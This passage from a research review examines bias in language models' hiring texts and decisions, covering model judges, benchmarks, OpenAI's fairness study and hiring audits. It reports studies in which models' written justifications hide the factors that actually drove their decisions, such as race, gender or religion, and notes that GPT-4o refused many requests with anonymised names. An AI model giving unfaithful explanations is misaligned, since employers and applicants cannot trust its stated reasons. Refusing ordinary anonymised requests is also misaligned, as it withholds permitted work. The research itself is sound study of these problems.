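| Llama 3 70B | 13 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 10 |
| Jurassic | 26 | 19 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 26 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 31 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that racial bias is the most prominent kind and that larger models are generally less biased, but the figures support both conclusions only weakly. Averaged over the nine models, the rate is 21% for race and 20% for gender, and the larger Llama 3 model did slightly worse than the smaller one on race.

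It is also unclear how many of these differences are false alarms. The false-alarm rate was a third in the validation, but it can't have been that high for every model, because Claude 3 Sonnet's total for gender was only 5%. A sound test would produce 5% by chance alone, and without a same-group comparison for each model, nobody can tell how far the other models' totals exceed chance. The percentages also don't show which group received the better texts, and all nine models are now old.

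### Models as judges

Similarity scores can't show which of two texts is better. A model judge, a language model that rates or compares texts, can estimate this, and OpenAI used one to compare ChatGPT's responses to users with different names. But if the judge's input includes the candidate's name, the name may affect the rating.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested whether a document's filename changes how recent models rate its writing. Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. The text of each document stayed the same, but the prompt gave it one of six filenames, including "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". He repeated each combination of model, document and filename 152 times, collecting 10,944 ratings.

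On average, the name Chen lowered the rating by about 0.05 points for Claude and Gemini compared with Sergey, and made no difference for GPT. The effects on individual documents were larger and went in both directions. Gemini rated an exam answer 0.24 points higher when it came from Chen, and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude's largest difference between any two filenames for the same document was 0.85 points, 44% of the gap between its average ratings for the best and worst documents. With only four documents, it's hard to say why the effect changes direction, though a second study, of 90 model-written texts, also found label effects that depended on the document. The names in Popov's study belonged to authors, not to the people described, but a judge that reacts to an author's name may well react to a candidate's.

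Research on peer review has found stronger effects of identity. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested models on more than 1,000 economics papers and found that they rated papers by leading male authors and elite institutions higher than the same papers without names. A judge's stated rating may also understate its preference. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) compared stated ratings with "soft" ratings, calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible score. One small model, Ministral 8B, gave the better-known institution a higher stated rating in only 4.3% of comparisons, but a higher soft rating in 68.6%. This hidden preference has little effect if a recruiter sees only the stated rating, but it could appear in that rating if the scale were finer.

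Blinding the judge means replacing names and pronouns with neutral terms in the texts and in any résumé it reads, so that it can't react directly to the name. The wording can still reveal gender, though. In the German study of anonymous profiles, even a simple classifier could tell men's and women's résumés apart. Blinding also doesn't correct a judge's preference for certain words. If a judge prefers "decisive" to "dependable", it will rate Matthew's text higher even with his name hidden. A tester can check whether blinding matters by showing the judge Text A under both names. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) similarly defines scoring bias as a systematic difference in scores when only irrelevant features change.

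The order of the texts is easier to control. Models may favour whichever option comes first, as Bhargava and colleagues found with identical job candidates. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time. If the tester always shows Matthew's text first, it wins 60% of the comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders brings the figure back to 50%.

Length is harder to handle, because a longer text may contain more useful information. If a judge rewards length for its own sake, Text B benefits from its unsupported sentence, and any model that writes longer texts for men will appear to write better texts for them. Testers can compare texts of similar length, or have the judge check each claim against the résumé instead of giving an overall rating.

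Checking claims still requires a judge, and the choice of judge affects the similarity scores. When Xu and colleagues replaced the Llama model that checks FiSCo's claims with three others, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.50 to 0.57. The models often disagreed about which pairs of texts were most alike, although Xu and colleagues describe the consistency as high.

### Whether short benchmarks predict long texts

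Testing a model with short prompts would take much less work than comparing thousands of letters. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether short prompts can replace longer texts for measuring bias about gender and occupation. Its short benchmark gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and records the probability that the next word is male or female. For the long texts, nine models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a given job, profiles of imaginary software users, and exercises for people learning English.

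The researchers used three measures, each averaged over 40 occupations. If p_m and p_f are the probabilities of a male and a female result for an occupation, neutrality is |p_m − p_f| and skew is p_m − p_f. Stereotype is the probability of the gender typical of the occupation minus the probability of the other. A model that makes 90% of mechanics male and 90% of nurses female has a skew of 0, because the two differences cancel out, but scores 0.8 on the other two measures.

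The short benchmark did not predict the results for the long texts. Choosing the model that looked least biased on the benchmark was no better than choosing at random. An earlier version of the paper, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), gives an example with three sizes of Llama 2. The middle-sized model was the least biased on all three short tests, but on only two of the nine combinations of measure and long task, fewer than the three expected by chance.

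Bias in one kind of long text didn't predict bias in another either, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories might still write unbalanced reference letters. Bouchard reached a similar conclusion using other measures, since his results varied more between sets of prompts than between models. Lum and colleagues tested only nine models, though, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and they could have missed a moderate relationship. They also measured only the gender of the person in each text, not how well the text described that person.

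*Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (Jeung, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models often favoured certain groups, but they were also overly protective of traditionally disadvantaged ones, which a tester might not expect. A justification might be overprotective in the same way if it uses a sentence to describe the obstacles a candidate has overcome instead of her results.

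### Datasets about work

Several datasets contain texts about people's jobs, but their labels record different things.

| Dataset | Texts | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | Single sentences about two workers, about 80 characters | Which worker a pronoun refers to |
| Bias in Bios | Real biographies, about 400 characters | Profession and gender |
| LABE | Generated letters, biographies and reviews of professors | Whether each sentence is agentic or communal |
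| FiSCo | Generated advice and descriptions of workers, about 270 characters | Which of two texts is closer in meaning to a third |
| Lum and colleagues | Generated stories, profiles and exercises | Gender, from a count of pronouns |

LABE comes closest to real justifications, and FiSCo is the only one of the five for which people compared the meaning of whole texts. People also checked FiSCo's prompts for realism, and only 82 of the 167 questions passed. None of the five includes recruiters' or other experts' ratings of how well a text makes the case for a candidate. Researchers could use such ratings to check whether a model judge rates justifications as recruiters do.

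## Evidence from real chatbot conversations

Most experiments on wording use prompts that researchers wrote, which may differ from what people really ask a chatbot to do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can test real requests because it has millions of them. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a study in which its researchers compared ChatGPT's responses to the same request when it was given different names for the user. The study covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains, with names that suggested two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White).

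### Fairness to the user

The names in this study are those of the chatbot's users. OpenAI calls fairness to the user *first-person fairness* and fairness to people whom an institution uses AI to judge *third-person fairness*. If a recruiter pastes Sarah Baker's résumé into a chatbot, fairness to Sarah is third-person. If Sarah asks the chatbot to write her own cover letter, she is both the user and the person described, so the study applies to her directly.

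This evidence applies much less to reference letters. When a professor asks ChatGPT for a letter about Sarah, the professor is the user. Changing the professor's name from David to Susan tests whether ChatGPT writes differently for men and women who ask for letters, but Sarah's name stays the same. Even if the professor's name made no difference, Sarah's name could still affect the letter.

ChatGPT can have access to a user's name even if the request doesn't mention it. People often give their names when they ask for help with an email, and ChatGPT's Memory feature can carry a name over to later conversations unless the user turns it off. If a woman signed an email in March, her name could influence the cover letter ChatGPT writes for her in June.

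Changing only the stored name produces a matched pair, but a real request may contain other clues to the user's gender. If Sarah's notes for the letter mention a women's football team, they still mention it when the stored name is changed to Matthew. The comparison measures only what the name adds to those clues, which may be less than the full effect of gender. OpenAI acknowledges that information other than names probably affects responses too.

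### How the study separates bias from chance

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had GPT-4o analyse the conversations and report general patterns to them. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses to the same request without being told which name went with which response. It then judged whether the difference would reflect a harmful stereotype under each way of matching the names to the responses.

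Most differences are harmless. In one of OpenAI's examples, users called Jack and Jill each typed "hi", and ChatGPT greeted Jack with "Hey" and Jill with "Hi". Neither user is worse off, although the difference fails a strict test of invariance.

A pair can also match a stereotype by accident, because ChatGPT's responses vary between runs. The study deals with this by calculating a net rate, which is the share of pairs that match a stereotype minus the share that reverse it. Suppose a model sometimes writes a warm but vague cover letter and otherwise writes one about results. Let p_w be the probability that a woman gets the vague letter and p_m the probability that a man does. A pair matches the stereotype if the woman gets the vague letter and the man gets the one about results, so

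net rate = p_w(1 − p_m) − p_m(1 − p_w) = p_w − p_m

If the probability is 30% for both women and men, 21% of pairs match the stereotype and 21% reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If it is 31% for women and 29% for men, about 22% of pairs match and 20% reverse, so the net rate is 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes run-to-run variation without having to separately compare two responses for the same name.

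However, averaging also cancels out real biases in opposite directions, so the measure can miss a model whose responses change with the user's name but don't consistently favour one group.

### How often stereotypes appeared

For GPT-4o mini, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% on average across all tasks. At a rate of 0.1%, if a million women and a million men made the same request, about 1,000 more women than men would get the stereotyped version. OpenAI argues that such rare patterns are worth measuring because they could do harm in aggregate, even though individual users are unlikely to notice them.

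Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks with long responses, and most common when users asked for a story. Users with female-sounding names got stories with female protagonists more often than users with male-sounding names did. Some people might welcome that, so even for stories, how serious the problem is depends partly on what counts as harmful.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased of the six models, and in some domains the rates for older models reached about 1%. All the newer models stayed below 1% on every task, including job-related ones, but 1% is ten times the overall average. Cover letters are fairly long and leave the model a lot of freedom, so their rate may be higher than that average.

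Versions of GPT-3.5 wrote the reference letters for Kelly and Joseph and the résumés in *The Silicon Ceiling*. Given the result for GPT-3.5, the biases those experiments found may have been unusually large for a ChatGPT model.

The researchers also tested models before they went through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for better responses. Biases were roughly 3 to 12 times larger before this training, so a task with a net rate of 0.1% in the finished model would have started with a rate of roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. A company that builds a résumé writer on a model without this training can't assume that ChatGPT's low rates apply to its product.

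A low rate of stereotypes also doesn't rule out differences that word counts detect. A model could make women's letters slightly less agentic, as ChatGPT did in the LABE benchmark, and still have a net rate close to zero, because someone comparing two such letters would rarely see a harmful stereotype. OpenAI did find occasional differences in tone, language complexity and amount of detail across all tasks, and in a cover letter a missing detail may matter more than a stereotype.

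### What "no difference in quality" means

Separately, the study found no significant difference in response quality between names associated with different genders, races or ethnicities. OpenAI gives accuracy and the rate of hallucination (the invention of facts) as examples of what was consistent across groups. For a cover letter, these roughly correspond to whether the candidate's record supports what the letter says, but they don't detect omissions.

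A non-significant result can mean that two groups are equal or that the test was too weak to tell them apart. For a simple comparison of two averages, the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level will detect 80% of the time is about

d = 2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of responses in each group. OpenAI's summary gives no margin of error for quality, so it is impossible to work out d for this study, but an invented example shows how much it depends on what the researchers average.

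A study could find no overall gender difference in ChatGPT's responses even if one task had a serious problem. Suppose each response gets a quality score out of ten, with a standard deviation of one point. Women's cover letters score half a point lower than men's, and the other 65 tasks show no difference. A researcher who tested only cover letters would need about 63 letters for each gender to detect the problem. If the researcher weighted all 66 tasks equally, the average difference would be less than 0.008 points, and detecting it would take about 273,000 responses for each gender.

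To show that cover letters are equally good, a researcher would have to test them separately and report a confidence interval, the range of differences that fits the data. If the whole range lay within a margin too small to matter, that would be evidence of equality. But the researcher would first have to choose the margin, which is as hard to justify as the ε in tests of invariance.

### Weaker evidence on race

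The study found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender, but this comparison depends heavily on GPT-4o's ratings. To check them, the researchers asked people to rate responses to public chats that GPT-4o had also rated. Its ratings matched theirs more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race and ethnicity.

GPT-4o's mistakes would cancel out in the net rate if half of them pointed in each direction. Real stereotypes appear in fewer than one in a thousand pairs, so even 90% may seem too low for measuring them. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pairs, its mistakes would outnumber the real stereotypes by twenty to one.

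Stereotypes that GPT-4o fails to recognise are a bigger problem. If the true net rate for a racial stereotype is 0.2%, but GPT-4o recognises only half of the pairs that match or reverse it, the measured rate will be 0.1%. The lower figure for race could therefore mean that ChatGPT stereotypes users less by race than by gender, or that GPT-4o is worse at recognising racial stereotypes. OpenAI says the definition of a harmful stereotype and GPT-4o's accuracy both need more work.

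The study used names common in the United States and mainly English conversations, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Outside researchers can't repeat the analysis of private chats, but OpenAI published the instructions it gave the models so that others could run similar tests on their own prompts.

### OpenAI's results for newer models

OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations and reports a version of the test in its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. This version uses more than 600 prompts. In each conversation, the user gives a name typical of men or women, such as Brian or Ashley, the model says hello, and the user then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the responses for harmful stereotypes.

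OpenAI published the following scores in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. Lower is better. OpenAI divided the model's actual test scores by ten because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal use.

| Model | Published score | Score on the test itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
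| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

The scores fell by 31% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, then rose by 27% with GPT-5.5, but neither change is clear evidence of a trend. If each of 600 prompts produced one rating, stereotyped or not, the margin of error for GPT-5.5's published score would be about 0.0025 in either direction. The other three models' scores fall within that range. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence interval of the other two.

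The published score is meant to estimate the difference in biased answers between male and female names in normal use. Read as a proportion, 0.0112 means about 1.1 extra biased answers per 100, more than ten times the average that OpenAI reported for GPT-4o mini in 2024. This doesn't show that ChatGPT has become ten times more biased, because the two tests used different conversations and dividing by ten only roughly corrects for the difficulty of the prompts. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain how the two figures are related, and readers can't tell from either figure how often the newer models stereotype ordinary users.

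The choice of prompts also limits comparisons between models. OpenAI picked requests that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. A newer model might do well on these but show different biases on requests that GPT-4o mini handled well, which the test would miss. If the chosen prompts are no more likely than others to produce bias in the newer model, dividing its score by ten will make it look less biased than it is.

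OpenAI ran the same test on GPT-5.6 later in 2026, again with GPT-4o as the judge, and presented the results in a chart. Both system cards cover only gender, and neither gives a separate score for résumés or cover letters.

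## Hiring scores and choices compared with the reasons given

An employer who asks a model to justify hiring a candidate will often also ask it to score the candidate or decide whether to offer an interview. Many researchers have run only *decision audits*, in which they change the identity cues in an application and record the model's score, choice or salary figure, but not its prose. These audits show which candidates a model prefers. A few researchers have also compared these preferences with the reasons the model gives for them.

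### Which candidates the models prefer

One of the largest audits, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), suggests that the bias has changed direction. It matched 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles to real US job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Fourteen models answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model released in 2023, accepted White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the other thirteen significantly favoured White candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

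A single 2023 model is weak evidence of a change between generations, and other audits of GPT-3.5 found the opposite pattern. Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs and made male and female versions of each for four racial groups. All eight models they tested, including GPT-3.5, rated women moderately higher than men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. They suspected that the school district's racial diversity might explain this, but GPT-3.5's ratings followed the same pattern when they substituted a mostly White district in West Virginia.

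*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found GPT-3.5 biased against men. The researchers took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction and made three versions of each, labelled male, female or not at all. Ten models scored the versions from 0 to 10, and the researchers ranked the versions by score. All ten models ranked the female versions higher on average. The difference was significant in at least one industry for seven models, and in all three for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The raw scores did not differ significantly for any model. Ranks can differ significantly when scores don't, because a rank records which version scored higher but not by how much. These audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they certainly used different tasks, and that may be enough to reverse the result.

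Alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and match human preferences, may explain why models favour women and Black candidates in so many audits. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models profiles of candidates for 177 occupations, with race, gender and any disability stated explicitly. The finished models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. For ten models, the researchers also tested a version from before alignment training. They report that the training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%.

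These percentages are large partly because the starting values were small. Wang, Shen and Thaler's coefficients imply that the advantage for women grew from about 3% to 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from about 2% to 10%, and the disability penalty from about 3% to 8%. Before alignment training, the models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, and the training increased that weight by 235 to 352%. The influence of gender and race therefore grew somewhat faster than that of qualifications, while that of disability grew more slowly. The researchers suggest that disabled candidates fare worst because alignment data cover disability less. In the safety portion of one model's published data, 4.6% of examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race, and the gap is wider among examples that argue for a group's equality. They did not test this explanation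 by training a model on different data.

The main exception to the pattern comes from a task without résumés. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, gave six mid-sized open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked them to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but the rate at which they chose the woman ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Without a résumé, a model can rely only on what it associates with the job, as it does when it invents a résumé. Llama 3.1 chose women more often when an advertisement mentioned empathy, and men more often when it mentioned supervision.

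These associations remained after the researchers adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half of the jobs. Advertised pay was about 9% lower in the jobs where Llama 3.1 chose women than in those where it chose men, and for Ministral the difference was about 57%. An employer who checked only the overall share of women would have missed this pay gap.

A model can look fair on one task and biased on another, even with the same kind of material. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had five models score résumés one at a time, then rank groups of five that contained one résumé for each race. When GPT-4o mini scored résumés separately, every racial group's average was within 0.03 points of the average for the unaltered résumés. In the rankings, where 1 is best, Black candidates averaged 1.7 and Native American candidates 4.3. (The paper also gives 1.3 for Black candidates,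 but the five averages must add up to 15, and they do so only with 1.7.) The models also differed on gender. Judging by the average ranks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the man first in 89% of pairs, while GPT-4o mini put the woman first in 75%. The résumés within a group came from different people, so these rankings are weaker evidence than strict matched pairs.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found a similar contrast in 22 models. When the models chose between two CVs for the same job, they picked the one with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs separately, those with women's names averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference. Forcing a choice between similar candidates lets a slight preference or an irrelevant detail decide the outcome. The models picked whichever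 CV came first 63.5% of the time, so the order mattered about twice as much as the name.

An auditor who ignores the order in which candidates are presented can get the direction of a bias wrong. In the main runs of Bhargava and colleagues' experiment with identical candidates, the candidate from the more privileged group always came first. The models tended to choose the first candidate, so they appeared to favour the more privileged group. Averaged over both orders, their choices leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised group.

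| Audit | Models | Task | Gender favoured | Race favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 | Rate teaching applications | Women | Black, Hispanic and Asian |
| JobFair | 10 | Score résumés with a stated gender | Women | Not tested |
| FAIRE | 5 | Rank résumés | Varies by model | Varies by model |
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | 6 | Choose "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" from an advertisement | Men, in most models | Not tested |
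| Rozado | 22 | Choose between two CVs | Women | Not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 (13 for gender) | Accept or reject a profile | Women or neither, except GPT-3.5 | Black or neither, except GPT-3.5 |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | 29 | Select from profiles with stated identities | Women | Black |

### Whether writing reasons changes the decision

An employer might ask a model to explain its hiring decisions in the hope of making them fairer. An explanation can influence a decision only if the model writes it first, because the model writes one word at a time and each word depends on the words before it.

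In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. For example, Tamil suggested an Indian candidate, and a robotics club suggested a man. Five variations of each résumé for each of the eight ethnicity and gender combinations produced 4,000 résumés. In one task, a model chose between an altered résumé and its neutral original. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded which groups reached the top score for each job. The models did both tasks twice, once giving only the choice or score and once writing a two- or three-sentence explanation first.

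Asking for an explanation had no consistent effect on bias. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the choices and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the shortlists, but some models became fairer. Tan and colleagues counted how many models moved in each direction on two measures of bias in each task. None of the four counts was statistically significant, which would have required at least 14 of the 18 models to move the same way. The paper's warning that explanations "may amplify bias" therefore applies to some models, not to models in general.

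Résumés with markers of Chinese and White men did best overall, and those with markers of Indian and Malay candidates did worst. Most of the American audits instead found a preference for women and minorities. Some of the markers may have had real value to an employer, since a robotics club can suggest technical skill and Mandarin is useful in many Singaporean jobs. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language, but résumés listing Chinese languages still won most often when language was the only difference.

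Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models decide which candidates to interview, using real résumés with different names. When the prompt described Meta's company culture and asked only for yes or no, three commercial models accepted Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

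Gaebler and colleagues tried the opposite change, removing the written summary that came before the rating. GPT-3.5 still favoured women and racial minorities, so an employer can't assume that a justification has made a decision fairer.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A justification may also give reasons that had little to do with the decision. Karvonen and Marks looked for this in cases where race or gender clearly affected the results. Across their experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. They searched the models' written reasoning for keywords about race and gender, and had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any explanation that gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's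 apparent race or gender changed. None of that reasoning acknowledged the candidate's race or gender.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such hidden factors. A language model reads a sample of applications and suggests details that might influence a decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. For each detail, the system writes two versions of each application, one with more of that detail and one with less, and compares the decisions. The researchers call a factor an *unverbalized bias* if it changes decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the explanations cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

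They found at least one such bias in the hiring decisions of all seven models tested. The effects on interview rates were about 3 to 5 percentage points, and those involving gender or race all favoured women or Black candidates. In many other tests, however, the explanations mentioned gender or race too often to meet the second condition. This count favours the models because an explanation that calls gender "not a factor" still counts as citing it. A model could therefore pass even if gender changed its decisions and its explanations denied this.

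One of their examples, from a test of loan decisions, shows how a factor can affect an explanation without appearing in it. Claude Sonnet 4 read two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, saying that creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Both explanations used the correct figures, and a loan officer might have accepted either.

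A hiring model could do the same with the logistics manager's résumé. It might recommend Sarah because "seven years and a team of twelve show that she is ready for a larger role", and reject Matthew because "seven years with a single team of twelve is limited preparation for a larger role". The résumé supports the facts in both sentences, so each would score well on support by the record. But the model would be treating the same facts as a strength for Sarah and a weakness for Matthew, which a tester can see only by comparing the two texts.

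Even so, the fact that an explanation doesn't mention race doesn't prove that it hides racial bias. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5's answers differed in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443. Suppose incidental features of the names, such as spelling or length, changed the answer equally often in each direction. They would then account for about 886 of these pairs, and race for only the other 510. An explanation that cited only qualifications would be incomplete in nearly every pair, because the name changed the answer, but in most pairs the name's racial association need not have been the reason. The evidence of racial bias is the imbalance across all the pairs, which can't be seen in any single explanation.

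### Instructions, deleted names and edited models

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether instructions could remove the bias, using four that ranged from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In simple tests like those in earlier research, the instructions kept the racial gap below about 2 percentage points. They stopped working when the prompt included realistic details such as the company's name, location and culture. In Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

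It is unclear why these details mattered so much. Phrases in Meta's description of its culture about welcoming people from all backgrounds might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, but the commercial models still showed a gap of similar size after the researchers removed those phrases. An instruction against bias leaves the information about race and gender in the prompt and relies on the model to ignore it, and small changes elsewhere in the prompt can evidently stop the instruction from working.

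Their alternative was to change the model's internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks took the average list for prompts about Black people and the average for prompts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction u that corresponds to race. They did the same for gender. For each direction, they then changed v to

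v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u measures how far the list extends along that direction, u has length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the average value is 3 for Black candidates and 1 for White ones, b is 2, and the edit sets every candidate's value to 2. It leaves the parts of the list at right angles to u unchanged.

This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College, was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using different prompts. However, it lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

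The edit is better evidence of what caused a decision than the model's own explanation. If neutralising the direction for race removes most of the gap, the model's representation of race probably helped to produce it. But Karvonen and Marks could edit only models whose internal workings are public, and the explanations they searched came from commercial models, so they did not show both findings in the same model. They also measured only decisions. An edited model might still write differently about men and women, or become worse at describing achievements connected with a candidate's identity, such as leading a society for Black engineers.

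Employers who use a commercial model can't edit it, but they can delete names from résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, compared deleting names with an instruction to ignore gender. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format, gave each one twelve male and twelve female names, and had five models score them from 1 to 10. The same résumés scored 0.16 points higher on average with female names. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, and not to infer gender from the name, lowered this advantage by only 0.02 points, which was not significant. Deleting the name removed almost all of the advantage.

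The second result was nearly guaranteed because the two versions differed only in the name, so removing it gave the models the same prompt twice. Real résumés contain other clues, and in Singapore the models could identify ethnicity and gender very accurately from languages, hobbies and activities alone. Deleting names can also cause new problems, as when GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the candidate's name.

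The same test shows that the bias has little effect on any one score. Even on their least random setting, the remaining four models gave different scores in 17% of pairs of identical prompts. Across all pairs, these differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times the average advantage for women. An applicant's score in this experiment therefore depended more on chance than on gender, although only the gender bias would consistently favour the same people.

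In the Japanese experiment, the models wrote their reasons after the scores, so the reasons could not have influenced the scores and were justifications for decisions already made.

### Even prose with uneven choices, and the reverse

A model can treat candidates unequally in its decisions while describing them similarly, because only the decisions depend on a cut-off. Suppose a model's preference for interviewing a candidate runs from 0 to 10, and it accepts anyone above 7. If the preference is 7.1 for Sarah and 6.9 for Matthew, only Sarah gets an interview. The model could still describe both as "an experienced manager who has led a team of twelve", so comparing the descriptions wouldn't reveal the difference. This is most likely when the model is very selective or must choose between similar candidates, as in Rozado's pairs.

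When candidates are far from the cut-off, a model can describe them differently and still make the same decision about both. If its preference is 9.1 for Matthew and 8.9 for Sarah, both get an interview, even if it calls him decisive and her dependable. A decision audit would count this as equal treatment. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, but its one-word answers don't show how it would have described them.

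A model's prose and its decisions can even favour different groups. Versions of GPT-3.5 wrote less agentic letters for women in the "Kelly and Joseph" study, yet rated women higher than men in the teaching applications and in JobFair. One possible explanation, which no one has tested directly, is that a model's wording follows patterns in human writing, while its ratings reflect later training that discourages discrimination against women.

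Bias in the prose matters most when a different person or system makes the final choice. If the model that writes Sarah's summary also selects candidates for interviews, a weak summary may do no harm, because the model has her whole résumé. But a recruiter who sees only the summary can't consider any qualifications it omits.

### What employment law tests

US selection-rate rules test outcomes, not wording. Under the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, a hiring process raises particular concern if one group's selection rate is 80% or less of another's. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to commission independent audits of software that classifies or recommends candidates. The auditors must publish each race and gender category's selection rate as a share of the highest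 rate, but as Gaebler and colleagues explain, the law doesn't require employers to act on a disparity. Gao and colleagues add that the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and calls for assessment and monitoring. They also report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action discrimination claims against Workday, which sells screening software. A justification has no selection rate, so these US tests don't measure it directly. If it includes a recommendation or influences a later choice, its effect may show up in the rates, but nobody has to check whether the text itself was fair. A rejected applicant might still use a biased description as evidence of unequal treatment.

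The four-fifths rule can also miss a clear bias in decisions. JobFair's version counts a tie between the male and female versions of a résumé as a selection for both. Suppose that 240 of 300 résumés tie, the female version wins 50 and the male version wins 10. The male versions then have 250 selections and the female versions 290. That ratio of 86% passes, even though the female version won five times as often when there was no tie. In JobFair's own results, statistical tests detected bias in every case that the rule flagged, and in others that it missed. Whether a gap passes also depends on how many people an employer selects. A gap of 12 percentage points passes if the two rates are 72% and 60%, but fails if they are 42% and 30%.

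## How human readers respond to the wording

A difference in wording can lose a candidate an interview only if readers react to it. In the hiring rationales that Keita and colleagues collected, every model's share of warm adjectives was higher for the female versions, by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, and its share of agentic adjectives was lower, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. About two thirds of the agentic adjectives were the word "strong". These figures can't show whether a recruiter who reads "strong" slightly less often about women would interview fewer of them. The best evidence on how wording affects readers' decisions comes from letters written by people rather than models.

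### The professors who rated 624 letters

The claim that communal wording lowers a candidate's chances rests largely on the 2009 study by Madera and colleagues. The study used 624 letters from applications for eight junior posts in one psychology department between 1998 and 2006. After counting the communal and agentic words, the researchers removed names and universities, replaced pronouns with forms such as "he/she", and gave the letters to six psychology professors. Each professor read 100 letters that nobody else rated and 25 that all six rated. They answered four questions on a nine-point scale, including how willing they would be to hire the candidate.

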